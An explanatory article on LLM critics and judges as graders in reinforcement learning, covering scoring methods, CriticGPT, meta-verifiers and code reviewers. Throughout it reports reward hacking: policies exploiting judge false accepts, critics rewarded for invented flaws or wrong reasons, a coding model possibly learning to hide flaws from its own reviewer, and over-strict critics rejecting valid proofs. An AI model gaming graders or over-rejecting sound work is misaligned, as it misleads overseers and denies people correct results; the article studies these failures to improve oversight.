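# LLM critics as graders: direct scoring, critique-based scoring and the effect of critic errors on training

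## What is an LLM critic, and how does it turn an answer into a score?

An LLM critic is a large language model (LLM) that reads an answer, usually another model's, and writes a *critique* of what is wrong or right with it. Developers use critics to help human reviewers find mistakes and to grade the answers of models in training. The grade is the *verdict*, which can be accept or reject, or a number on a scale. A language model that gives verdicts is a *judge*. One model can do both by writing a critique and then giving a verdict, though many judges give only a verdict. Papers also call judges verifiers, graders or reward models.

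### How scores train a model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the *policy*, writes answers to a prompt. A program, a person or an LLM judge scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. The score used in this adjustment is called the *reward*. It is the only measure of quality in the process, so the policy learns to write whatever scores well.

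A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or group-relative training, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical reasoning model, introduced. The policy writes a group of *G* answers to the same prompt, 64 of them in that paper's experiments. Each answer *i* receives a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, and the algorithm converts it into an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

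An answer's advantage is the difference between its score and the group's mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it in an answer with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

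Suppose a judge accepts two answers out of eight, with a reward of 1 for each accepted answer and 0 for the rest. The mean is 0.25 and the spread is 0.43, so the accepted answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If the judge accepts only one answer, that answer gets +2.65. When nearly all answers in a group pass, or nearly all fail, the spread is small and the advantages are therefore larger, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a bias of the method. If all eight answers receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

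The word "critic" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic methods, the critic is a *value function*, a network that estimates how much reward the policy can expect from a given point onward but writes no critique. PPO, the algorithm that GRPO modifies, trains this network alongside the policy, typically at a similar size, and uses its estimate as the baseline for each score. GRPO uses the group's mean score as the baseline instead, so it doesn't need to train the network. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, therefore describes GRPO as eliminating the "value function (critic)". A training run without this kind of critic can still get all its rewards from an LLM critic.

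### Why a model does the grading

For some tasks, a short program can score an answer by comparing it with an answer key or by running code against tests. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) notes that training with such scores as rewards has mostly been limited to math word problems, code generation and logic puzzles, where reference answers have a clear structure. Programs make mistakes even on these tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, gives the example of a string comparison that treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

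Most requests have no answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested chat assistants on prompts such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, followed by an instruction to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. A program can check the first letter of each sentence, but it cannot easily check whether the post is engaging, and older metrics that count word overlap with a reference text do not help much. Human graders can judge this, but they are slow and expensive.

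In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI models to point out flaws in summaries, and human labelers given these critiques found about 50% more flaws. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had an Anthropic model criticize and rewrite its own harmful answers according to a short list of written principles, then used the rewritten answers as training examples. In a separate stage, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and the researchers trained a scoring model on those comparisons to provide the reward. Zheng and colleagues (2023) gave grading by a prompted model its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, and reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. By 2024 researchers were training judges to write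 a critique and a score together.

### From an answer to a number

In *direct scoring* the judge reads the prompt and the answer and gives a verdict with no written reasoning before it. The traditional design adds a small output layer that turns the language model's internal state into one number. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, describe how such a judge learns from pairs of answers to a prompt *x*, where a person or a stronger model has marked one answer, *y⁺*, as better than the other, *y⁻*. Training minimizes

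$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where *r* is the judge's number and σ squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the better answer's number pulls ahead. Only the difference enters the formula, so a score of 0.4 from such a judge means little until there is another score to set beside it. On tasks with right and wrong answers, developers can train the same kind of layer on labeled solutions, and the number then estimates the probability that a solution is correct. In both cases the model has to do all of its reasoning in a single pass through the network.

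A judge can also keep its ordinary text output and produce a score by answering a yes-or-no question. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) puts "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" after the problem and the solution, and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. Saunders and colleagues used nearly the same quantity, the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Because the score is continuous, it can rank a solution at 0.95 above one at 0.55, even though both amount to a yes.

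The same idea works with a longer scale. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, asked models to rate texts from 1 to 5 and ran into two problems. One digit, often 3, tended to dominate, and the models gave whole numbers even when the prompt requested decimals, which left many texts tied. Their solution weights each possible score *s<sub>i</sub>* by the probability that the model assigns to it:

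$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$$

GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities, so G-Eval estimated them from 20 sampled ratings. This raised GPT-4's average rank correlation with human ratings of summaries only slightly, from 0.502 to 0.514. G-Eval is also direct scoring, even though its prompt includes a list of evaluation steps written by a model, because those steps describe how to grade the task in general and the judge's reply contains only scores.

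In *critique-first scoring*, one model writes a critique of the answer and then gives the verdict. In the version by Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, the score is the probability the judge assigns to "Yes" given the problem, the solution and its own critique. Because a single critique may contain errors, they sample 32 critiques of the same solution and average the resulting probabilities. Ankner and colleagues keep the numeric output layer and add the critique to its input. In their example, the critique identifies a method missing from an answer about improving reward models, and the layer outputs 0.379.

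A language model writes from left to right, so a critique can influence the verdict only if it comes first. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats "critique, then verdict" and "verdict, then critique" as different protocols. A judge that explains its verdict afterwards is still scoring directly, however good the explanation looks.

In *two-model scoring*, a critic reads the question and the answer and writes a critique, then a separate judge, human or model, reads all three texts and gives the verdict. Saunders and colleagues used human judges, as did the OpenAI team behind CriticGPT, a critic for computer code. A separate judge can dismiss a bad critique. This may be necessary because the critic of Saunders and colleagues had to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect. They also trained their model to check its own critiques.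 Given the question, the answer and the critique, it outputs yes or no on whether the critique is valid and helpful.

### Scales, pairs and rubrics

All of these judges can give binary or graded verdicts. The choice affects group-relative training because answers with equal scores get equal advantages. Zhang, Li and colleagues compare true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, and measure how often two answers in a group tie. In their example of eight rewards, six are 0.8 and the others are 0.6 and 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs tie. When a judge can only accept or reject each of eight answers, at least 12 pairs must tie. A finer scale can separate more answers, but it helps only if the extra distinctions reflect real differences in quality.

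A judge can also compare two answers and name the better one. Zheng and colleagues found that comparisons can pick up small differences that separate scores miss and depend less on the choice of judge model, but that the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers. A group of 64 answers has 2,016 pairs. GRPO also needs a number for each answer, so developers have to convert the comparisons into scores, for example by training a scoring model on them, as Bai and colleagues did. Both comparison and single-answer grading work with or without a critique. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, includes one judge that only names the better answer and another that writes its own reference answer and analyzes both candidates before deciding.

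A further choice is between one verdict on the whole answer and a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that the judge checks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses rubrics specific to each prompt, with a yes/no verdict on each criterion. The usual reward is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k z_k}{\sum_{k} \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *z<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. Criteria that describe a fault have negative weights. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and shows no faults scores 1.

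Papers differ on how to treat negative weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses the formula above and limits the result to between 0 and 1. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives credit for each fault an answer avoids, and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, an empty answer that meets none of the criteria scores 0 under the first method and 0.2 under the second, which gives it credit for avoiding the fault.

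When criterion scores are added up, an answer that fails a critical criterion can make up the lost reward on easier ones, a problem *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls compensation. Nominal weights can also mislead. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may correctly separate met from unmet criteria, but by different margins. If meeting one criterion moves the judge's score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another moves it from 0.4 to 0.6, then at equal weights the policy gains four times as much reward from the first. The alternative in *Rubrics as Rewards* is to give the judge the whole rubric and have it produce a single overall score. This removes the explicit sum, but also the record of which criteria the answer met.

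### One wrong answer, graded seven ways

A problem in *Generative Verifiers* shows how much these outputs differ. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix for $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, and he gets 20% off for bundling the two. How much does he save? The correct answer is $34, because the bundle costs $16 and his new total is $26. In the solution under review, $10 is mistakenly used as the price of both bundled services together instead of each one, which gives a bundle price of $8 and savings of $42. The other steps are correct.

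The numeric-layer and critique-first results below come from Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues. The remaining rows use invented but plausible values.

| Grading method | Output for the $42 answer | What a reader cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric output layer | 0.999 | Any reason for the score |
| Verdict token | "Yes", with probability 0.90 | The source of the remaining doubt |
| Weighted average of scores 1–5 | 4.3 (10% on 3, 50% on 4, 40% on 5) | Whether the lost 0.7 reflects style or arithmetic |
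| Critique-first | A critique that marks the $8 bundle as incorrect and expects $16; "No"; average score 0.0015 | From the average alone, how the separate critiques differed |
| Two-model | Critic: "The discount applies to two services, so the bundle costs $16." Judge: reject | Whether the judge checked anything the critic left out |
| Comparison with a $34 answer | "The other answer is better" | Whether either answer is correct |
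| Rubric: correct total (weight 5), applies discount (2), subtracts from $60 (2), shows steps (1) | 0.5, with only the first criterion unmet | From the total alone, which criterion failed |

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues chose this problem to illustrate their method, so the gap between 0.999 and 0.0015 doesn't show how often a critique helps. In a less clear-cut example of theirs, a solution about the equation of a line contains an algebra mistake. The numeric layer gives it 0.827, and the critique-first judge gives it 0.438. The second score is an average of 32 verdicts, which could all be uncertain or could be split between critiques that found the mistake and critiques that missed it.

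### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A *false accept* is a bad answer that the judge grades as good, usually because it missed a flaw. The 0.999 score above is an example. A *false reject* is a good answer that the judge grades as bad, often because it reported a flaw that isn't there. For example, a judge that applied Tim's discount to Netflix as well would calculate savings of $36 and reject the correct answer of $34. When the judge gives a score on a scale, applying these terms requires a cutoff between good and bad scores.

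What counts as an error also depends on what the developer wants to reward. Gupta and Joshi note that a correct final answer reached through flawed steps counts as an error if the grader is supposed to reward valid reasoning, but not if it checks only the result.

The meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" vary between papers. In work on training rewards, including the survey by Gupta and Joshi, a positive is a reward, so a false positive is a false accept. In work on bug-finding, a positive is a bug report, so a false positive is a report of a bug that does not exist. If the judge relies on that report, the result is a false reject, the opposite error. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the CriticGPT paper, avoids the ambiguity by using the term "hallucinated bugs".

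*Exploitable errors* are false accepts that the policy can learn to trigger, for example with a stock opening phrase. They can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the policy's score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. Researchers can't detect this from the training judge's scores alone, because those are the scores that rise. They therefore check the policy's answers with a *reference grader*, a stronger or more trusted judge that they keep out of training. For example, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained policies on the verdicts of two smaller judges and evaluated the results with a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B.

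## How are critics trained, and what goes wrong in their critiques?

A judge can reach the right verdict but give wrong reasons in its critique. The critique may miss a real flaw, report one that isn't there (an *invented flaw*), or include *nitpicks*, which are complaints too trivial to matter. To train a critic to avoid these errors, developers have to reward good critiques, so they need a way to recognize them. Comparing a verdict with a known label is easy, but checking the reasons means testing every claim in the critique against the answer.

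### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

LLM judges often reject a bad mathematical proof without finding what is wrong with it. For *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts marked 888 model-written proofs as valid or invalid and located the errors. GPT-5.5, on its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% were rejected with an explanation that agreed with the experts' notes. Requiring this agreement lowered scores on invalid proofs by an average of 12.3 points across all the models tested. Scores on valid proofs hardly changed, probably because an acceptance leaves little to explain.

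Critics can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons when they judge everyday writing. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. A human expert preferred the second of two responses for four reasons, including that the first left out the product's name and ran over the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred the second response, but because it carried the label "Under 100 Characters" and used emoji. It never counted the characters, and it gave none of the expert's reasons. The stronger o3 reached the same verdict and gave three of the four. A reward based only on the verdict would score the two critiques equally.

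Human graders also have trouble judging critiques. When McAleese and colleagues asked pairs of contractors which of two code critiques was better overall, the contractors often disagreed. Maja Trębacz, who worked on CriticGPT and on OpenAI's later code reviewer, reports that even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge a review comment on code they don't maintain. In her talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), she describes comments from Codex on her own code that she first thought were wrong, but found to be right after an hour of digging.

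### CriticGPT and planted bugs

To train CriticGPT in 2024, OpenAI had people create flaws in answers themselves, so that they would know what a good critique should contain. CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest because it read short answers and could not run code, but the same problem of grading critiques arises with later critics.

A contractor inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review. The contractor also ran an existing critic on the altered code to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

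The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, and how good it was overall. A *reward model*, here a direct-scoring judge of critiques, learned to predict the overall rankings. PPO then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

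Raters agreed with each other much more when they had a description of a known bug to check against. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on unaltered code, and these did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that the raters' disagreements had produced a poor reward model. One drawback of planting bugs is that CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Another is that the contractors who planted them don't make the same mistakes as a language model.

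At the end, a search procedure controlled how much the critic wrote. CriticGPT's critiques consist of quoted passages of code, each followed by a comment. The search forces the model to begin a quotation, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces another quotation from each. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

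$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

A larger λ favors longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. OpenAI could adjust this balance by changing λ, without retraining the critic. The standard setting gave about four comments per critique.

### What CriticGPT found and what it invented

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs, so natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier contractor had caught, are the fairer test. On these, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. The paper attributes part of the lead over ChatGPT to fewer nitpicks and invented problems.

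McAleese and colleagues also estimated that, without special training, ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to miss as few planted bugs as CriticGPT. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it applies to CriticGPT without the search step and to planted bugs, which made up most of its training.

The critic was also useful outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of those cases. Second contractors working without a critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of that gap may be due to selection, since the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

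One of the paper's sample critiques contains both a valuable finding and a nitpick. The task was to write a function that opens files only inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with that text. CriticGPT flagged that files in a similarly named directory would pass the check, which is a security hole. It also flagged that the function opened files only for reading, although the task had not mentioned writing.

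Human critiques had the lowest rate of nitpicks and invented bugs, and prompted ChatGPT had the highest. CriticGPT fell in between, at a rate McAleese and colleagues still considered "quite high". Critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and models that caught more real bugs also invented more. Without the search step, CriticGPT made fewer false claims than ChatGPT, but its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete.

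Teams of a person and CriticGPT managed the trade-off between comprehensiveness and false claims better than any model alone. Contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's but contained fewer false claims, and raters preferred them to critiques by unassisted people 60.4% of the time. People still miss some false claims, and OpenAI reports that trainers sometimes mislabeled an answer after reading about an invented bug.

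Critiques also did not significantly improve accuracy on harder code, when contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming-contest problem was correct. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find wrong ones that looked convincing, and the critic, with one attempt per solution, couldn't spot the bugs. The project did not test whether better critiques lead to a better policy, because that would have taken a separate training run for each balance between missed and invented bugs, which was too expensive.

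### Checking the critique with a second model

Critics of mathematical proofs can earn a reward for invented flaws, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain. Their critic reads a problem and a proof, lists the issues it finds, and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs in the same way, and the first version of the critic trained on the reward

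$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where *s′* is the critic's score and *s* is the expert's. The format term is 1 if the output contains the required parts and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because its fifth step assumes the result. A critic that also gives the proof 0 gets the full reward, even if it justifies the score by citing a division by zero in the second step, which contains no division. This loophole exists only for flawed proofs. If the proof is perfect, a critic that invents a fatal flaw and scores the proof 0 gets no reward.

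To close the loophole, experts graded the critiques themselves, according to whether the stated issues existed and justified the score. Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a second model, the *meta-verifier*, which reads the problem, the proof and the critique and rates the critique's quality. This rating became a third factor in the critic's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

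The terms are multiplied, so an accurate score can't make up for a false critique. In the example, the imaginary division would reduce *R*<sub>meta</sub>, and therefore the whole reward, to zero or nearly zero.

Adding the meta-verifier's check raised the average quality of critiques on held-out proofs from 0.85 to 0.96 but did not change the accuracy of the proof scores. The true improvement in critiques may be smaller, because the meta-verifier provided both the training reward and this quality measurement. The critic could have learned to write critiques whose flaws the meta-verifier misses, and only an independent grader could detect those flaws.

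Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs automatically. The critic wrote several critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier checked every reported flaw several times. If a majority of checks confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If the checks confirmed no flaws, it got a score of 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced all human labels, and they matched expert judgment well in spot checks.

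Kong and colleagues compared two kinds of reward for training proof critics. They rewarded one critic for its verdicts alone and another for how well both its verdicts and its reasons matched experts' notes. They then added components to the second version one at a time and tested each stage on 94 proofs.

| Version of the critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
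| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| + more difficult proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| + repaired, correct proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| + acceptance only if eight separate passes all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding critics for their reasons helped, but the gain over rewarding only the verdict was fewer than five proofs on this small test. The mix of training examples mattered more. Critics that had seen mostly flawed proofs became too ready to reject, and adding about 1,200 correct proofs reversed this. Models produced these by repairing flawed proofs according to the experts' suggestions, and stronger models checked the results.

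Critics that grade too strictly also reject correct work over minor points. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in the main test, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these rejections to over-strict grading. In those cases, the model treated customary omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless notation choices as real errors.

### Rewarding reasons when there is no proof to check

Wang and colleagues applied the same principle to ordinary preferences between two answers. They split human annotators' explanations of their choices into separate points. Another model paired the judge's reasons with these points, one to one, so that a single vague remark could not count several times. The judge's reward was its score for the reasons multiplied by its score for the verdict, which was 1 if the verdict matched the human choice and 0 if not.

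A comparison judge was trained in the same way, but only on verdicts. The two judges earned nearly identical verdict rewards during training, but the quality of their reasons diverged. The share of human reasons that the judge recovered fell from 25% to 21% with verdict-only training and rose to 37% with the combined reward. Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other grew from 18% to 62% of the verdict-only judge's reasons, but almost disappeared with the combined reward. On creative writing that other people had annotated, the combined reward raised the recovered share much less, from 23.9% to 25.3%, while verdict-only training lowered it to 16.8%.

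Rewarding only the reasons didn't work either, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own critique. A policy trained with rewards from the combined-reward judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, against 62.0% with the verdict-only judge. On difficult general prompts the difference was within the margin of error.

The main drawback of this method is that it needs human explanations. Wang and colleagues doubt that models can replace the annotators yet, because even the strongest judges they tested recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) extends the idea to images. Its critic must justify each rejection of an image, and a second model checks whether the stated fault is really there.

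### OpenAI's code reviewer

When a critic reports a bug that doesn't exist, it has often made a mistake in tracing the program. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found this pattern on programming-contest problems, where the critic steps through a correct program incorrectly and then bases its objection on the wrong result. A critic that can run the program can catch such a mistake before reporting the bug.

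OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) presents GPT-5-Codex, a coding model with specific training for code review. It explores the whole codebase, follows the connections between files, and runs code and tests to check suspected problems. OpenAI's blog post *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that these tools alone helped an ordinary GPT-5 catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms, and that dedicated training improved it further. The training aimed to raise the share of comments worth a developer's time, but the post gives no reward formula. To measure the result, experienced engineers rated review comments on recent changes to open-source projects for correctness and importance.

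More context doesn't always help. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a test of code review on real proposed changes, every tested model did worse when the prompt included file contents than when it showed only the changed lines. Access to a codebase may still help a reviewer that looks up what it needs and tests its guesses, even if reading it all at once would distract a model.

OpenAI deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. In the usual terms, it gave up some *recall*, the share of real flaws that the critic reports, for higher *precision*, the share of reported flaws that are real. The team's reason is that developers stop using a noisy tool, and a tool that they ignore protects nothing. Its criterion for a useful comment is the expected benefit, which amounts to

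$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

where *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, *S* is the cost that a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of having a person check it, and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. Suppose that checking a comment takes half an hour and a false alarm costs another hour. A comment about a bug that would cost ten hours later is worth posting if it has more than a 14% chance of being correct. If the bug would cost only one hour, the chance has to be above 75%. This is why a comment about a typo can have negative value even when it is right. Developers can shift the balance by instructing the reviewer to report only critical bugs or everything it finds.

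When a critic grades code during training, no developer has to check its comments. It can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer has to infer what the developer intended. The OpenAI team therefore wants training-time checks to catch as many mistakes as possible and accepts that they may be over-sensitive. It warns against using one critic for both training and deployment, because a policy trained with an over-sensitive critic may produce overly cautious or stylized code. False alarms can also deny good answers their reward during training.

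When the reviewer comments on a code change inside OpenAI, the author revises the code in response 52.7% of the time. It comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a revision, compared with 53% for comments on human-written changes. These figures measure usefulness only roughly, because an ignored comment isn't necessarily wrong and an author may accept a poor suggestion. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and Trębacz warns that it could learn to write code with flaws that its own reviews miss. The team watches for this by comparing results on human-written and model-written code.

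### Finding more flaws without inventing more

Newer critics show the same trade-off. In *SWE-PRBench*, GPT-4o had the lowest rate of invented comments, at 0.19, and a Llama model had the highest, at 0.42. Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3 found more of the real issues than GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet did, but also invented more.

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) studied code review tools in actual use, with data from more than 500,000 proposed changes on the code-hosting site GitHub. It counts a comment as useful if the developer then acts on it. Between March and April 2026, developers acted on 66.1% of the Codex reviewer's comments, which put it fifth among 15 tools for precision. It was not in the top five for recall, as one would expect from OpenAI's choice to favor precision. However, Cubic Dev AI came first for precision, at 75.5%, and third for recall, so a better tool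 can gain on both. Human experts judged that 60.7% of 150 sampled comments from the various tools identified real issues. Two of the researchers work for companies whose tools are in the ranking.

One remedy is to filter comments after the critic has written them, as CriticGPT's human partners did. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) uses a separate module to reconsider each comment before posting it. Depending on the underlying model, 25% to 38% of its comments matched those in a reference set (precision), and it recovered 12% to 20% of that set (recall). Two versions of Claude Code without this module had higher recall, at 23% to 29%, but a precision of only 7% to 8%. The filter thus lowers recall but greatly raises precision. These precision figures are probably too low, because reference sets leave out real issues. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues examined a different set of 136 issues and found 41 concerns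 missing from it that at least three tools had raised independently.

Training can also target precision directly. *PreciseCoder* (2026) studies program-repair models, which show the same fault as critics when they "fix" correct code. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model left correct programs alone 30.6% of the time. Rewarding it only for passing tests lowered this to 19.3%. A reward that also favored precise edits raised it to 48.0%, even though the training data contained no correct programs. Kong and colleagues needed correct examples to make their critic less strict, but this result suggests that rewarding precision could do so without them.

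Developers' reactions are another source of training data. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues trained a small open model to prefer comments that developers had acted on over comments they had ignored. Its combined score for precision and recall rose by 3.3 points. When trained to prefer the ignored comments instead, the model scored 6 to 9 points lower than with the correct labels. Other researchers reward the critic when a revision based on its critique is better than the original answer, so they don't have to grade the critique itself.

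None of this guarantees that a grader can understand the critique. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) addresses this by requiring the critic to support every claim with a *witness*, such as a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction within the answer. A claim counts only if a verifier can confirm it within a fixed budget of effort. For a supposed bug, the critic would have to supply an input on which the program fails. The critic may also object that the answer leaves out too much to be checked within the budget.

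## Is a score more accurate when a critique comes first?

A score is usually more accurate when a critique comes first, if the answer contains something to check, such as a calculation, and the judge has been trained to reason at length. On questions of taste the gain is smaller, and writing a brief critique first can make an ordinary chat model's scores less accurate.

Researchers mostly measure a judge's accuracy on test sets of answer pairs. Each item has a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. The judge is right if it scores that answer higher, so guessing gets about 50%. RewardBench, the most widely used set, has 2,985 pairs on chat, safety and reasoning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* that judges score close to the maximum on RewardBench and that its format gives some answers away, because in the math problems the better solution often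 puts its result in a box, while the worse one puts it after the heading "# Answer". In RM-Bench, the two answers differ in small points of content, and in the hardest pairs the style favors the worse answer. JudgeBench uses difficult problems for which one answer is objectively correct.

### What a critique can add

A direct scorer has to find every flaw in one pass through the network. A judge that writes a critique first can redo a calculation and compare its result with the answer's. In the critique of the $42 cable answer, for example, the judge calculated that the bundle costs $16.

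The judge can also write several critiques of the same answer. Suppose it finds a mistake in six critiques out of ten, and scores the answer 0 when it finds the mistake and 1 when it doesn't. A single critique then gives the bad answer full marks four times in ten. The average over many critiques settles near 0.4, which puts the answer below a correct one that nearly always gets 1. In general, averaging estimates

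$$\text{score}(x,y) = \sum_c p(c \mid x,y)\,\text{score}(x,y,c)$$

where *c* runs over the critiques the judge might write of answer *y* to prompt *x*. Averaging removes the luck of the draw but not a mistake that all the critiques share. If the judge overlooks a flaw every time, the average is still 1.

### Learning from example critiques

In 2024, Ankner and colleagues trained two kinds of judge on the same preference pairs. One scored answers directly through a numeric layer, and the other wrote a critique first and passed it to the same kind of layer. To train the second judge, they first had it imitate critiques of the training answers written by Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model. The judge then wrote its own critiques of those answers, which replaced the larger model's in the training set. Finally, the numeric layer learned to score the better answer higher with the judge's own critique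 as part of its input.

Critiques raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points for one with 70 billion. Much of this gain depended on the second step. When the researchers instead trained the numeric layer on the larger model's critiques, accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the 8-billion judge, more than its whole gain, and by 3.03 points for the 70-billion judge, about half of its gain.

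The comparison is somewhat biased toward critiques, because the larger model's comments gave the second judge information about the training answers that the first judge didn't get. The gain was also smaller when the judges picked the best of 16 answers, with critiques raising the win rate of the chosen answers by 1.84 and 0.89 points. *RRC* (2026) reports a similar gap in reinforcement learning, where judges that give their verdict as text ranked answers much better than judges that give a number, but were only marginally better as a source of rewards.

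Two other designs from the same period differ in where the critiques come from and how the score is produced. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes Critic-RM as needing no larger teacher, because the judge writes the example critiques itself and learns from the ones that pass a filter. The generative verifiers of Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues use the probability of "Yes" as the score, so they need no numeric layer. They learn both the critique and the verdict through ordinary next-token prediction.

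### Learning by trial and error

Lee and colleagues see two weaknesses in learning from fixed example critiques. The judge's own critiques drift away from the examples as training goes on, and a critique that reads well doesn't necessarily help the scoring. Reinforcement learning avoids the first problem and needs no example critiques, because the judge trains on its own critiques and receives a reward whenever the verdict that follows matches the label.

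DeepSeek-GRM and Meta's J1, both from 2025, are early judges that write a critique before scoring. DeepSeek-GRM also writes its own grading principles for each prompt before it critiques the answers. In results that Wu and colleagues collected, neither clearly beats direct scorers of the same size. The 70-billion-parameter J1 scores 82.7% on RM-Bench, against 73.8% for the direct scorer INF-ORM, but only 60.0% on JudgeBench, against INF-ORM's 70.2%. DeepSeek-GRM averages 76.7% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, against 76.9% for a Skywork direct scorer of the same size. These judges had different training data, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the critique.

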